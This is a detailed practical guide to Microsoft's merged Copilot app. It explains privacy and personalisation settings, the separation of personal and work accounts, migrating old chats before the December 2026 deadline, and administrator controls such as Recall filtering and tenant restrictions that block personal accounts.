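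Personalisation is where the two accounts differ most in everyday use. At home, Ruth's chats can affect what she sees in other Microsoft products. If she asks Copilot about a holiday, Bing and MSN can show her related content, and what she does there can influence Copilot in return. These are the main controls for a personal account, all found under Settings and then Personalization:

| Setting | What happens when it is off | What it doesn't change |
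|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Copilot stops saving new memories | Existing memories remain until the user deletes them |
| One shared experience | Copilot stops exchanging activity with Bing, Edge and MSN for personalisation | Edge has its own control, and personalised ads are a separate choice |
| Web search | Copilot stops searching the web for answers | Saved chats and memories remain |
| Allow ads personalization | Ads in Copilot no longer use past chats or memories | Ads can still reflect the current conversation |

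If a friend of Ruth's uses Copilot without a subscription and turns off personalised ads, a question about running shoes can still produce an advert for running shoes, because Microsoft bases generic ads on the latest part of the conversation. With personalisation on, Microsoft could also use last month's chats about marathon training.

Ruth probably won't see ads in Copilot, because she pays for Microsoft 365 at home and Microsoft mentions ads there only for people without a subscription. Her chats could still influence the ads she sees elsewhere. The Privacy Statement allows Microsoft to use Copilot prompts for "relevant advertising" and makes no exception for subscribers. Microsoft does rule out targeting ads based on what people write in emails or "human-to-human chat", but that exclusion doesn't cover conversations with Copilot. If this bothers her, she can also turn off personalised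 ads on the privacy dashboard, which applies the choice to all Microsoft services.

For work accounts, Microsoft promises to follow the organisation's instructions, so such uses are much more limited. Enhanced Personalization can tailor Ruth's answers, but her firm can turn it off. Microsoft doesn't share even the Bing queries with advertisers.

### How well supported the commitment is

Microsoft's promise about data flow between the accounts is strongest on the work side, where a contract supports it. If Microsoft copied the firm's prompts into Ruth's personal account without being asked, the firm could argue that Microsoft had broken its duty to use the data only as instructed. Ruth has no equivalent contract covering information that moves from her personal account to the firm's. She can rely on Microsoft's public statements and its Privacy Statement, but the consumer terms give Microsoft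 broad permissions and don't guarantee that Copilot will work as intended.

The merger doesn't seem to have changed the business terms. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a year of updates to the Product Terms, up to 15 November, and has no entry about combining the apps. This fits Microsoft's statement that its protections for organisations remain the same. It also suggests that the merger added no new contractual promise to keep the two accounts apart within one app.

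There is less technical evidence. Fowler and Asböck both found that the app reloaded when they changed accounts, as expected if it opened a separate session for each, but their tests don't show what happens on Microsoft's servers. In its guide to enterprise data protection, Microsoft also cites ISO/IEC 27018, an international standard for protecting personal data in cloud services. Compliance with a general standard is evidence of good practice, but it doesn't test the boundary between accounts in this app. Microsoft cites no audit or independent test of that boundary in its support page on the merger or its August notice.

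Ruth could test this herself by asking her personal Copilot to remember an invented name for her cat, then switching to her work account and asking for the cat's name. If work Copilot gave the invented name, something would have gone wrong. If it didn't, that would be reassuring about Copilot's answers, but the test wouldn't cover logs or other stored data.

Keeping the accounts separate can't prevent failures within one of them. In a summary of a Microsoft video from February 2026, HubSite 365, a website about Microsoft software, reported that Microsoft had released a worldwide fix for a fault in Copilot Chat. The fault let Copilot summarise protected Outlook email drafts that it should have left alone. This happened within the work side, and HubSite 365 did not report that any data had reached a personal account. The fault also came before the merger, so it isn't evidence that combining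 the apps weakened the boundary. It still mattered to organisations that relied on this protection for confidential drafts.

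## Moving a personal account to the merged app

Microsoft asks people with personal accounts who used an older version of the consumer app to sign in to the updated one by 31 December 2026 to keep their "eligible chats and content". Anything that hasn't moved by then can't be moved later. People with work or school accounts have little to do, because their chats stay where they were and the changes to the app are mostly visual.

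Microsoft doesn't define "eligible" in that notice. It also doesn't say whether or when it will delete anything that isn't moved, according to Xcelcor's *Old Copilot chats must move by December 31* (2026), an article from a small security news site that checked Microsoft's help pages on 4 December. It is safest to treat 31 December as the last chance to save anything from the old app.

### People who used only the old consumer app

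Ruth's friend Owen has no subscription and used only the old consumer app, on his PC and his phone. Microsoft moves him to the updated app on the PC and the web and guides him through the change, but he has to download the updated app on his phone himself. His chats should carry over once he signs in with the same personal account.

The old Copilot app kept only the last 18 months of conversations, so if a user moves on 10 December 2026, their oldest chat will probably date from June 2025. Someone who used the old app without signing in has no saved history to move.

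Owen can still chat, create images and upload files for free. He can also open Word, Excel and Outlook from the new app and connect his email and calendar. But his free use depends on Microsoft's available capacity, and Microsoft has acknowledged that some people will reach their limits sooner than before, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft’s Copilot Merge Eats Your OneDrive Space and Cuts Features*.

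### People who used only the old Microsoft 365 app

Ruth's sister Clare has a personal account without a subscription. She used the old Microsoft 365 app to find her documents and never opened the consumer app. The merged app has a new icon and slightly different menus. Its one real benefit for her is Copilot Chat, which she can now use at no extra cost and without changing anything in her account.

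This doesn't give Clare Copilot inside her documents. Office Watch notes that the merger doesn't affect Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, where access still depends on the plan. A subscriber who used only this app will notice even less change, and will still have higher limits than Clare.

The December deadline probably doesn't affect either of them, since Microsoft addresses it to people with content in the old consumer app.

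### People who used both apps

Ruth used both apps with her personal account. She asked the consumer app about recipes and holidays, and used the Microsoft 365 app for the household budget. Microsoft combines the two histories, so she should find the recipes and the budget in a single list.

"Merged" here means that two personal histories become one. Her work chats are not part of it.

Before the merger, the consumer app showed read-only copies of chats from the Microsoft 365 app if the user had the same personal account in both. To continue one of these chats, the user had to go back to the Microsoft 365 app.

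Microsoft describes this merging only for people who used both apps with the same personal account. If Ruth had used a second personal account in the consumer app, she should expect two separate histories and would need to sign in to each account before the deadline.

On her phone, Ruth needs the updated download, as Owen does. She doesn't gain free chat, because her subscription already included it.

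### What moves and what doesn't

The table covers content from the old consumer app. Several retired features ended or began to disappear on 18 August 2026. Microsoft updates accounts in batches, so someone whose account hasn't moved yet may still be able to save some of this content.

| Content | What happens to it | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats, including voice conversations | Move to the Copilot app | Sign in by 31 December; export a copy first |
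| Images and other creations | Most move | Download the important ones |
| Uploaded and generated files | Move to OneDrive | Check that they have arrived |
| Projects | Appear as Notebooks in the left-hand menu | Look there before reporting them missing |
| Group chats | End when the account updates, from 18 August; Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of the history | Copy messages and download images before the update |
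| Podcasts | Unavailable since 18 August | Only copies downloaded earlier survive |
| Deep Research reports | Existing reports remain; no new ones since 18 August | Open in Word and save |
| Copilot Labs creations | Don't move | Download before the account updates |
| Memories | Unclear | Copy out anything important |

Copilot Labs was a collection of experiments, including some that could produce 3D models and audio clips. Microsoft now directs people who want early features to its Frontier programme and a site called MAI Playground.

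Mico, an animated character that reacted during voice chats, is also no longer in the main app. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, Mico continues as a tutor in Learn Live, but users lose their saved colours and looks. Voice chat continues. Copilot on Samsung and LG televisions ended on 1 December, as Xcelcor reported.

Xcelcor also looked for a statement about memories and found only that those saved by Copilot Tasks, a feature for delegating jobs, don't move. If Owen has spent months telling Copilot about his training injuries, he could ask the old app what it remembers and paste the answer into a document.

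### Whether group chats survived

Group Chat let several people share one conversation with Copilot. Suppose Owen used it to plan a running weekend with four friends. He wrote some of the messages, and a friend made a map of the route.

Microsoft has published two incompatible descriptions of what happens to that conversation. In August, Microsoft said on its main page about the merger that it would turn each group chat into a one-to-one conversation with Copilot. Owen would keep his own messages and creations but lose the others' prompts and images, including the map. In its answers about retiring features, Microsoft says group chat "threads, messages, and content" do not carry forward.

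News reports differ in the same way. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026) and Office Watch described the conversion to one-to-one chats, while Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess* reported that the messages would be lost. Each version had support from a Microsoft page, so the reports of lost chats were not simply mistakes.

In both versions, the group can't continue and the map is gone once Owen's account updates. The versions differ on what happens to his own messages. Xcelcor's reading of the help pages in December supports the less favorable version, but that report is secondhand. Owen should look for the weekend conversation in his chat list, but he shouldn't count on finding it. If his account hasn't updated yet, he should copy the whole conversation and download the map now.

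### Podcasts and Deep Research reports

Copilot could turn a topic into a podcast with computer-generated voices. In July, Windows Central's *Microsoft just pulled a Sony* (2026) reported that users would have no way to save their podcasts. Microsoft later described a way to download them from the web, one at a time. The podcast feature and the download option both ended on 18 August, and shared links stopped working. Anyone who had not downloaded their podcasts by then has probably lost them.

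Deep Research searched many sources and wrote long reports. Microsoft stopped consumers from creating new reports on 18 August but kept the old ones. Subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium, the most expensive home plan, can find theirs in Researcher, which replaces Deep Research. Personal and Family subscribers can find theirs in their chat history, according to Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app*.

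That guidance doesn't cover where people without a subscription should look. Microsoft has promised not to delete saved reports and made no exception for these users, so Owen should check his chat history and save any report he finds as a Word document.

Only Premium subscribers can create new reports with Researcher. In August, Notebookcheck gave the US prices as $9.99 a month for Personal, $12.99 for Family and $19.99 for Premium. If Ruth has Personal, upgrading so she can create reports again would double her monthly bill at those prices. Office Watch suggests Copilot Notebooks as the closest free substitute for research based on a user's own sources.

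### How the move affects OneDrive storage

Old Copilot files moved to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, count towards the same storage limit as a person's documents and photos. A free account has 5 GB. Microsoft 365 Personal and Family have long included 1 TB (about 1,000 GB) per person.

Suppose Owen already has 4.7 GB in OneDrive. In the old app he has 200 images of 2 MB each and 10 uploaded PDFs of 10 MB each:

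- Images: 200 × 2 MB = 400 MB
- PDFs: 10 × 10 MB = 100 MB
- Total to move: 500 MB, or 0.5 GB
- OneDrive after the move: 4.7 + 0.5 = 5.2 GB

Owen would be 0.2 GB over his limit. The same files would fill a tenth of an empty free account, but only about 0.05 percent of Ruth's 1 TB. The transfer is therefore a problem mainly for people whose free accounts are nearly full and for anyone who has made a lot of images.

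In its guidance on the merger, Microsoft doesn't explain what happens to files that won't fit. Owen should make room before he moves by clearing old photos out of OneDrive or deleting Copilot chats and files he no longer wants. If he has already moved, he can manage the Copilot files directly in OneDrive.

Office Watch compares the transfer with Microsoft's earlier decision to count Outlook.com attachments towards the OneDrive limit. It suspects a sales motive for the transfer, as for the rest of the merger, but offers no evidence. It also acknowledges the advantage of letting people see all their old uploads and images in one place instead of searching through chats. Microsoft doesn't respond to the criticism in its merger guidance. It says only that more storage is available with a subscription, which does little for people who wanted to keep using Copilot for free.

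### People who signed in with Google or Apple

Someone who signed in to the old consumer app with a Google or Apple account can find their old chats by signing in to the new app with the same account.

This matters most for people who also have a Microsoft subscription. Suppose Owen's wife signed in to the old app with Google to chat but bought Microsoft 365 with an Outlook address. She may have two personal accounts, one with the chats and the other with the subscription. Microsoft doesn't promise to combine them, so she should first sign in with Google to save the chats and then decide which account to use from now on.

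In its instructions for the old app, Microsoft tells Apple users to delete their history in the app instead of on the privacy dashboard. They choose Account, then Privacy, then "Clear my history".

### Differences between countries

Microsoft announced the same move and December deadline for every country. The old app did not offer personalisation in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, so people there may have no saved memories to look for after the move. Copilot Labs also varied by location, but Microsoft expects to retire it everywhere it was available.

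### Exporting chats before the move

Xcelcor advised people to copy important chats by hand because it found no export option in the help pages it checked. There is one on the privacy dashboard, and Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* gives the steps:

1. Sign in to the dashboard with the personal account and open the Copilot section under "Empower your productivity".
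2. For the old consumer app, choose "Copilot apps" and then "Export all activity history".
3. For chats in the merged app, choose "Copilot in Microsoft 365 apps" and then "Export all Copilot Chat activity history".

Each export is a CSV file, a table that opens in Excel. Ruth should make both exports, because she used both apps and one file may not contain everything. She should open the files to check them before relying on them. They keep the text of her prompts and Copilot's answers but are harder to read than the original chats.

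### If chats are missing after the move

Missing chats may still be transferring. Xcelcor reports that Microsoft says the app may show a link to existing chats during the transfer. Owen should check the account switcher first, then close and reopen the app or refresh the web page. If the chats still don't appear, he can open the three-dot menu at the top right and choose "Send feedback", then "Report a problem".

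Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge browser can also stop working during the move. On 27 October, Windows Central's *Microsoft's Copilot migration can leave Edge Sidebar users without the AI assistant* reported that several of the site's staff had seen a message warning that the process could take a few days and require restarting Edge. Until the sidebar works again, people can use copilot.com in an ordinary tab.

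Waiting may not solve every case. On the Microsoft Tech Community forum, a Windows 10 user reported that personal chats from July to September had disappeared from the desktop app and the web after an update. The user had checked the account, restarted the app and looked in Notebooks. The chats were also missing from an export. One report can't show how common this is or whether the move caused it, but it is a good reason for Owen to export his history before he signs in to the new app, and to report any gap well before 31 December.

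## Preparing a business for the merged app

A business doesn't have to do anything to receive the merged app, and most of its security settings carry over. An administrator still has to check any settings that refer to an old app's file name or web address, set the Recall filter again and replace two phone controls that no longer work. Another change to prepare for comes on 3 January 2027, when links in the Windows and Mac apps will start opening inside Copilot by default.

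Suppose Ruth's building firm has 200 staff, and Daniel manages their computers and phones with Intune, Microsoft's tool for sending settings to devices. He should test the desktop app on a pilot group, tell staff what has changed, decide whether to allow personal accounts, check his existing policies, and confirm the result on each platform.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Entra policies should still work because Microsoft kept the app's ID, but some Windows settings identify a program by its file name, which has changed. When Asböck tested the new app for Topedia Blog, Task Manager listed copilotapp.exe instead of M365Copilot.exe. A rule that names the old file, such as one in security software, could fail to apply to the new one.

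| Setting | Does it carry over? | What Daniel needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entra policies based on the application ID | Yes | Nothing |
| Security and compliance settings for work accounts | Yes | Nothing |
| Tenant restrictions on personal accounts | Yes | Check that they match the firm's decision |
| Network rules that allow *.cloud.microsoft | Yes | Nothing |
| Network rules that allow only m365.cloud.microsoft | No | Allow the new address |
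| Recall filter for the old consumer app | No | Add the new app |
| Other rules that name M365Copilot.exe | Probably not | Add the new file name |
| Two phone-only controls over Copilot Chat | No | Choose another control |

### Testing the desktop app on a pilot group

Some of Daniel's colleagues probably have the new desktop app already, but a pilot group is still useful for testing new policies. itelio's *Opt in selected devices to test the updated Copilot desktop app* recommends a representative mix of Windows and Mac devices. Daniel could choose ten people, including Ruth, two Mac users and someone who often works from building sites.

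Asböck followed Microsoft's instructions for a Windows pilot in August:

1. Check that Edge Update, the program that updates the Edge browser and also installs the new Copilot app, is version 1.3.253.25 or later.
2. Import Microsoft's Copilot update policy file into Intune, along with the Windows template it depends on.
3. Enable "Updater Experimentation and Configuration Service Control".
4. Enable "Copilot Unification Allowed" for computers that already have a Copilot app. For the others, set the install policy to "Force Installs".
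5. Assign the settings to the pilot computers only, then wait a few hours.

Asböck's computer didn't update at first, because he had installed the old app from the Microsoft Store. He asked an AI model to read the update log, and it suggested that Edge Update didn't recognise Store apps. After he uninstalled the old app, Edge Update installed the new one. This was only one computer, but other firms could easily have the same problem. Microsoft told administrators to deploy the old Microsoft 365 app through Intune as a Store app in its guide to that app.

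Computers outside the pilot group may get the app automatically with Microsoft's office software. Microsoft paused these installations, but said in a notice updated in June 2026 that it would resume them that month (Microsoft, 2025). The app doesn't install automatically in the European Economic Area or on computers that get Office updates through the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel. To prevent automatic installation elsewhere, Daniel can open Device Configuration in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, choose "Modern Apps settings" and clear the Copilot app's automatic installation box.

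On Macs, the Office installer includes a small program that downloads Copilot. Daniel can leave it out by setting InstallCopilot to false for com.microsoft.m365copilot, as Microsoft explains in its notice on the Mac installer.

Pureinfotech reported that the two old Windows apps can remain side by side during the transition. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) describes a setting, RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp, that uninstalls the consumer app. It works only if the computer also has the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, the user didn't install the consumer app, and nobody has opened it in the past 28 days. Microsoft introduced this policy before the merger gave both apps the same name, so Daniel should try it on one computer first.

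### Telling staff and deciding on personal accounts

The new name and icon make a lot of training material out of date, including screenshots, slides and intranet pages with instructions to click the old icon (futurework.blog, 2026). Firms that updated their guides in August may need to do so again, because the new Home page has a different navigation pane, according to Microsoft's October feature round-up (2026).

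Daniel's message to staff can be short:

> The Microsoft 365 Copilot app is now called Microsoft Copilot and has a new icon. On the web, use copilot.cloud.microsoft. On a computer, look for the "Work" label under your profile before you enter anything about the firm.

The message should also tell staff whether they can use personal accounts on the firm's devices. A firm could previously discourage personal chat by removing the consumer app, but that no longer works because the merged app has both personal and work chat. If the firm doesn't allow personal accounts, Daniel can block them with tenant restrictions, which the next section explains. If it does, staff need to know what they can't paste into a personal chat.

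### The new web address and the firm's network

The new address, copilot.cloud.microsoft, is in the same domain as the old one, m365.cloud.microsoft, so a firm that followed Microsoft's network recommendations and allowed everything under *.cloud.microsoft doesn't need to change its rules. If Daniel's firewall allows only the old address, the redirect will send staff to a page they can't open. According to Microsoft's October schedule, this problem could have started in early November for firms still blocking the new address.

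The desktop app could fail too. Office Watch said it appears to be the Copilot web page inside a separate program, and Microsoft's pilot instructions require access to the new address. Daniel should test the address from the office and through the firm's remote connection. Traffic to the address in the firewall's log doesn't prove that a computer has the new app, because Asböck's computer was already contacting it on 4 June, two months before the merger.

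Some firms may have blocked the address to stop staff from using Copilot. Microsoft doesn't support this method and warns that it can cause faults in other Microsoft 365 apps. The controls below are safer.

### Keeping Copilot out of Recall

Recall, which takes snapshots of the screen, works only on Copilot+ PCs, a group of newer Windows computers, and the user has to turn it on. Microsoft says the snapshots stay on the computer, but anyone who gains access to them could still see a payroll question from Ruth's work chat or a medical question from her personal chat.

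Firms must set the Recall filter again for the new app, using the policy "Set a list of apps to be filtered from snapshots for Recall". According to the policy text on admx-offsec-nl.pages.dev, an administrator enters each app's file name or Windows app identifier, separated by semicolons. The old filter doesn't cover the new app, probably because the new app has a different file name.

Daniel could enter copilotapp.exe, the name Asböck saw in Task Manager. Asböck didn't test it with Recall, so Daniel should try it on one computer first. If his list already contains ms-teams.exe, the new value would be "ms-teams.exe;copilotapp.exe".

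It is unclear whether the policy works on Windows Pro. The policy text limits it to the Enterprise and Education editions, but a 2025 table from Microsoft also includes Pro. A firm with Pro laptops can't rely on either description without testing the policy first.

*Protect Sensitive Apps from Windows Recall using Intune* recommends allowing about eight hours for the policy to arrive. Event 814 in the computer's Event Viewer shows that Windows has received the policy, and the filter takes effect after a restart. The better test is to open Copilot and check the Recall icon near the clock for a filter badge, which shows that the filter is working for the app on screen.

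Users can also filter the app themselves in Recall's settings, as Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains. The settings list only installed apps, so users can't filter the new one until it's installed. An app filter doesn't cover Copilot in a browser, which needs a website filter.

If this is too unreliable, Daniel can set AllowRecallEnablement to 0, which Microsoft says makes Recall unavailable. A firm with Microsoft's data loss prevention tools can also use the policies described in Microsoft's *Endpoint DLP expands protection to Copilot PC Recall snapshots* (2026) to keep sensitive content out of snapshots. These policies are off by default. They are best used as a backup because they depend on recognising the content.

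### The phone controls that stopped working

Some organisations used two older controls to restrict Copilot Chat in the phone app: the Intune setting com.microsoft.office.officemobile.BingChatEnterprise.IsAllowed and the "Analyze content" privacy control.

Microsoft (2026) announced in notice MC1454386 that neither control would restrict Copilot Chat any longer. The change was due to start in mid-August and finish by late September, so administrators should now assume that both controls have stopped restricting chat. The change affects people who could already use Copilot Chat on the web or a computer. It shouldn't restore chat for anyone whose organisation has blocked it on every platform.

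The main replacement is in the Microsoft 365 admin center, where Daniel can open Integrated Apps, select Copilot and limit it to certain people or groups. This also affects Copilot on the web, in the desktop app and in Outlook, so it isn't an exact substitute. Microsoft doesn't offer a new phone-only control in its notice. Daniel could remove the app from the firm's phones, but people might still open Copilot in a phone browser.

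### Other controls over Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat appears in several programs, and they don't all use the same control. These are the main ones for work accounts:

| What to control | Setting | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot app, Outlook and web chat | Copilot in Integrated Apps | Blocking everyone includes people with the paid licence |
| Teams | Copilot in the Teams admin center | Some firms now manage Teams apps together with Integrated Apps |
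| Edge toolbar | Microsoft365CopilotChatIconEnabled | Doesn't apply to a browser profile signed in with a personal account |
| Web searches | "Allow web search in Copilot" | Chat still works, but without current information from the web |

Unpinning Copilot Chat doesn't remove it from the Copilot app. The pinning setting stopped applying to the app in July 2025 in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and in January 2026 elsewhere. Turning off "Let users access Microsoft apps" doesn't remove Copilot either.

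Old Edge settings may also stop working. Microsoft's *Unifying Copilot Chat policy controls* (2026) announced that sidebar and extension policies would no longer affect Copilot Chat. The change was still in development in April, but Daniel can set the toolbar policy now. Microsoft says disabling that policy removes the Copilot button, while leaving it unset lets users decide.

The Integrated Apps block can leave traces of Copilot. In *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat*, Asböck (2026) found error messages in places where Microsoft seemed to have overlooked a Copilot feature. Blocked users appeared simply as "Work accounts", and Asböck added a link to an explanation for them. An administrator can also remove chat based on work data from people with the paid licence while leaving Copilot in Word and Teams. Their chat is then labelled Basic, so they may think they have lost their paid licence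 and contact the help desk.

Blocking work chat while allowing personal accounts could lead employees to put work material in personal chats. Ruth could switch accounts in the same app and paste a client's invoice into her personal chat, where the firm's protections don't apply. If Daniel wants to avoid this, leaving work chat available may be safer.

### Links that open inside the app

The new desktop app can open web pages in a pane beside the chat. Until now, work users have had this feature only if an administrator turned it on. Topedia Blog's *In-app browsing in the new Copilot desktop app will be enabled* (2026) reports that Microsoft will turn it on by default during January, starting on the 3rd. To keep links opening in the normal browser, an administrator needs to set BrowsingEnabled to Disabled before that date.

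An administrator should set the policy for the in-app browser pane explicitly, even if he wants the pane on. In its August policy list, Microsoft (2026) described browsing as available when the policy was unset, but Topedia Blog's *In-app browser in the new Copilot desktop app* (2026) found it off in October. After the policy changes, users may need to quit Copilot from the taskbar, because closing the window leaves it running.

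The app has its own Edge profile, so restrictions that Daniel applies to users' Edge accounts may not work in the pane. He can use the app's URLBlocklist and DownloadRestrictions policies instead. The EdgeEntraCopilotPageContext policy controls whether Copilot can read the pages people open there. If he leaves it unset, Copilot can read them outside the EU but not within it.

Turning off the pane doesn't stop Cowork from visiting websites during a task. On Windows, a separate policy called CopilotCoworkToolActionsEnabled controls whether Cowork can act on a user's behalf.

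### Government clouds and deferred release

Microsoft runs separate clouds for US government customers: GCC, GCC High and DoD (Department of Defense). It didn't offer the August desktop pilot to organisations in "special cloud environments" and promised an update when that changed. The worldwide dates for the general rollout may not apply to government customers either, because Microsoft often lists their clouds separately from "Worldwide". The change to the phone controls covered all three clouds.

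Web search is off by default in GCC and DoD until an administrator configures its policy. In government clouds, the pinning setting controls Copilot Chat only in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. In its November round-up, Microsoft (2026) said Cowork had reached GCC that month and would reach GCC High in December. A staff guide written for businesses may therefore show features that government workers don't have yet.

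Organisations on deferred release receive some changes later. Microsoft's August notice gave them a separate date only for the web redirect, and the October schedule replaced that date. They got no extra time for the new name, the phone apps or the Recall filter.

### A checklist for the 200-person firm

Suppose Daniel's firm uses Microsoft's ordinary business cloud and has 150 Windows laptops, 10 Macs and 120 phones. Of the laptops, 25 can run Recall, and all 25 have Windows Pro. He can use this checklist in December:

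| Task | Sign that it worked | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test the app on ten computers | Version 152 or later in the app's settings | The old version remains after a day; check for a Store installation |
| Tell all 200 staff | People can find the app and their work account | Calls about a "missing" Microsoft 365 Copilot app |
| Decide on personal accounts | A test account gets in or is blocked, as intended | The result differs between a laptop and a phone |
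| Test the new address | Work chat opens in the office and remotely | A firewall warning or a blank app |
| Filter Copilot from Recall | The badge appears and new snapshots leave Copilot out | No badge after the policy arrives and the laptop restarts |
| Replace the phone controls | A blocked test user can't open chat | The user can still chat on a phone |
| Check Teams, Outlook and Edge | Each matches the firm's decision | Copilot remains in one of them |
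| Set the browsing policy by 2 January | Links open where Daniel intended | Links open in the wrong place after a full restart of the app |

The browsing policy has the nearest deadline. Daniel should also test the network early, because a blocked address can make a successful installation look faulty. Once the pilot works, he can check a few computers in each department, at least one Mac and both kinds of phone. Microsoft's Copilot Chat usage report can help him find problems he missed. For example, if the number of people using chat fell from 60 in October to 15 in December, he should check the new address before assuming that staff have lost interest.

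If the Recall badge doesn't appear on the first Pro laptop, Daniel should check the file name and restart the computer. If event 814 appears but the badge still doesn't, the Windows edition may be the cause. He could then make Recall unavailable on all 25 laptops. Staff could no longer search their snapshots, but the firm would no longer depend on a filter that may not work on Pro.

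## Blocking personal accounts on work devices

If Daniel decides against personal accounts, he has to block sign-in with them. Microsoft points administrators to tenant restrictions, an Entra ID feature that controls which outside accounts people can use on an organisation's devices or networks. Two administrators have shown that the restrictions keep personal accounts out of the Copilot app on Windows. But they also affect sign-in to Outlook, Teams and Edge, and people often get a looping sign-in window instead of an explanation.

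### Why blocking web addresses is no longer enough

Before the merger, a firm could keep personal Copilot off its network by blocking a few web addresses. In its May guide, Microsoft listed five for personal accounts: copilot.microsoft.com, copilot.com, copilot.ai, bing.com/chat and bing.com/copilotsearch. Work chat had its own addresses, so a firewall could block personal Copilot and still allow work chat.

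Fowler found that personal Copilot in the merged app uses the same address as work Copilot, copilot.cloud.microsoft. If Daniel blocks that address, Ruth loses her work chat, but if he allows it, she can also reach her personal chat. He can keep any existing blocks on the old addresses, but he can't rely on them to block personal Copilot.

### The app has no sign-in policy

Microsoft's published list of policies for the Windows and Mac app covers browsing inside the app, component updates and whether Cowork can act for the user, but not who can sign in. The list dates from 18 August, and Microsoft had not added a sign-in policy to it by 21 November.

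Two other controls don't fully block personal accounts. In September, *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat for Copilot Premium and Basic users* (Asböck, 2026) described a new control that turns off chat only for the organisation's own users. Windows also has a setting that stops apps from using Microsoft accounts, but it doesn't cover sign-ins on websites, so Ruth could still open personal Copilot in a browser.

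Fowler asked the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's admin center how to block personal accounts. Its answer was to use Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules, and set an "Account Type" field to Microsoft accounts. He tried to follow the steps and found that the field doesn't exist.

### How tenant restrictions work

Tenant restrictions apply when someone uses an outside account on the firm's device or network. Ruth's account at the building firm is not an outside account, so the policy doesn't apply to it. Her personal and charity accounts are both outside accounts.

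The control consists of a policy that Microsoft stores in Entra ID and a signal from the device or network that makes Microsoft apply it. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* gives the steps for the policy. Daniel needs the Security Administrator role and an Entra ID P1 or P2 licence, which the firm's Business Standard plan may not include.

1. In the Entra admin center, open External Identities, then "Cross-tenant access settings", then "Default settings".
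2. Under "Tenant restrictions", select "Edit tenant restrictions defaults". If the firm has no policy yet, create one.
3. Copy the tenant ID, which identifies the firm, and the policy ID.
4. Choose "Block access" for all external users and for all external applications.
5. Save the policy.

Nothing changes for Ruth at this point, because her laptop isn't sending the signal yet.

Microsoft treats all personal accounts as members of one organisation, with the tenant ID 9188040d-6c67-4c5b-b112-36a304b66dad. If Daniel's default policy blocks every outside organisation, it already blocks personal accounts. He needs to add this ID under "Organizational settings" only if he wants a different rule for personal accounts, such as blocking them while allowing accounts from other companies.

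A rule for personal accounts applies to everyone, so Daniel can't exempt Ruth alone, though he can exempt particular apps. Microsoft gives the example of a firm that blocks personal accounts but lets staff use them on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's training site.

The signal is a header, a line of extra information attached to a sign-in request. According to *Upgrade your tenant restrictions to v2* (Bley, 2024), the header in the first version listed every permitted organisation, so administrators had to edit it on every proxy (a server that passes on the firm's internet traffic) when the list changed. In the current version, the header contains only the firm's tenant ID and the policy ID. Microsoft looks up the policy, so Daniel can change the rules in Entra without reconfiguring the devices.

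Suppose Ruth tries to add her personal account to the Copilot app on her work laptop:

1. She enters her private email address.
2. The request reaches Microsoft's sign-in service with the firm's two IDs in the header.
3. Microsoft finds the firm's policy and checks whether it allows personal accounts.
4. The policy blocks them, so the sign-in fails and the app can't open her personal chats.

At home, her own laptop sends no such header, and the same account works normally.

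According to Microsoft's guide, a block on personal accounts doesn't cover "passthrough authentication", in which some apps use Entra ID to sign in consumers. Microsoft says Office.com and many Azure apps work this way. The Copilot app shares an application ID with "OfficeHome", so an administrator could reasonably worry that the exception covers it. But Fowler and Asböck both found that personal sign-in to the Copilot app failed, which is better evidence than the general warning. Daniel should still test the web version separately.

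### Three ways to send the signal

A firm can send the signal through Global Secure Access, through its own proxy or from each Windows computer.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Secure Access | Included in Entra ID P1 and P2; installing it takes time | Windows, Macs, iPhones and Android, in any browser | A large project for a firm that doesn't already use it |
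| Corporate proxy | P1 or P2, plus a proxy that can decrypt sign-in traffic | Devices whose sign-in traffic passes through the proxy | Misses other connections; decryption doesn't work on every platform |
| Windows device policy | P1 or P2, plus a way to send settings to computers | Edge and many apps on managed Windows 10 and 11 computers | Still in preview; doesn't protect Chrome or Firefox |

All three apply the same Entra policy, so any of them can also block personal accounts in other Microsoft services.

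#### Global Secure Access

Global Secure Access is a Microsoft service that routes a device's traffic through Microsoft's network. With its client program installed on a device, the service can apply the policy wherever the person is working. Microsoft calls this version universal tenant restrictions.

Universal tenant restrictions seem to need only Entra ID P1 or P2. Microsoft's licensing table lists them under both, and Microsoft's *Tutorial* (2026) on the wider set of features confirms this. Fowler wrote that they need the Entra Suite, which he said now comes with Microsoft 365 E5, but the Suite is for other parts of the service, such as filtering general web traffic. A firm with P1 therefore doesn't have to upgrade just to block personal accounts.

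Fowler's stronger objection is that the rollout is "a rather large project" to take on for this purpose alone. According to Microsoft's *Global Secure Access and Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026), Daniel would have to turn on the Microsoft traffic profile, set Entra ID's addresses to "Tunnel" and install the client. He could instead connect a whole branch office to the service, but Microsoft requires at least 50 licences for that.

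Once the service is running, the remaining step in Microsoft's *Tutorial* (2026) on tenant restrictions is to open Global Secure Access, then Settings, then "Session Management", and turn on "Enable Tenant Restrictions for Microsoft Entra ID and Microsoft Graph". The administrator then tests the setting by signing in with an outside account that isn't on the permitted list.

#### A corporate proxy

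With a proxy, Daniel doesn't need to install anything new from Microsoft. He sets the proxy to add the header to requests for four addresses: login.live.com, login.microsoft.com, login.microsoftonline.com and login.windows.net. The proxy has to decrypt those requests before it can add the header. Microsoft has rules about third-party products that handle Microsoft 365 traffic, but it supports decrypting requests to these addresses for this purpose.

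If the firm used the first version of tenant restrictions, it may already send a header with the value "restrict-msa" to login.live.com. Daniel has to remove that header because it conflicts with the new policy.

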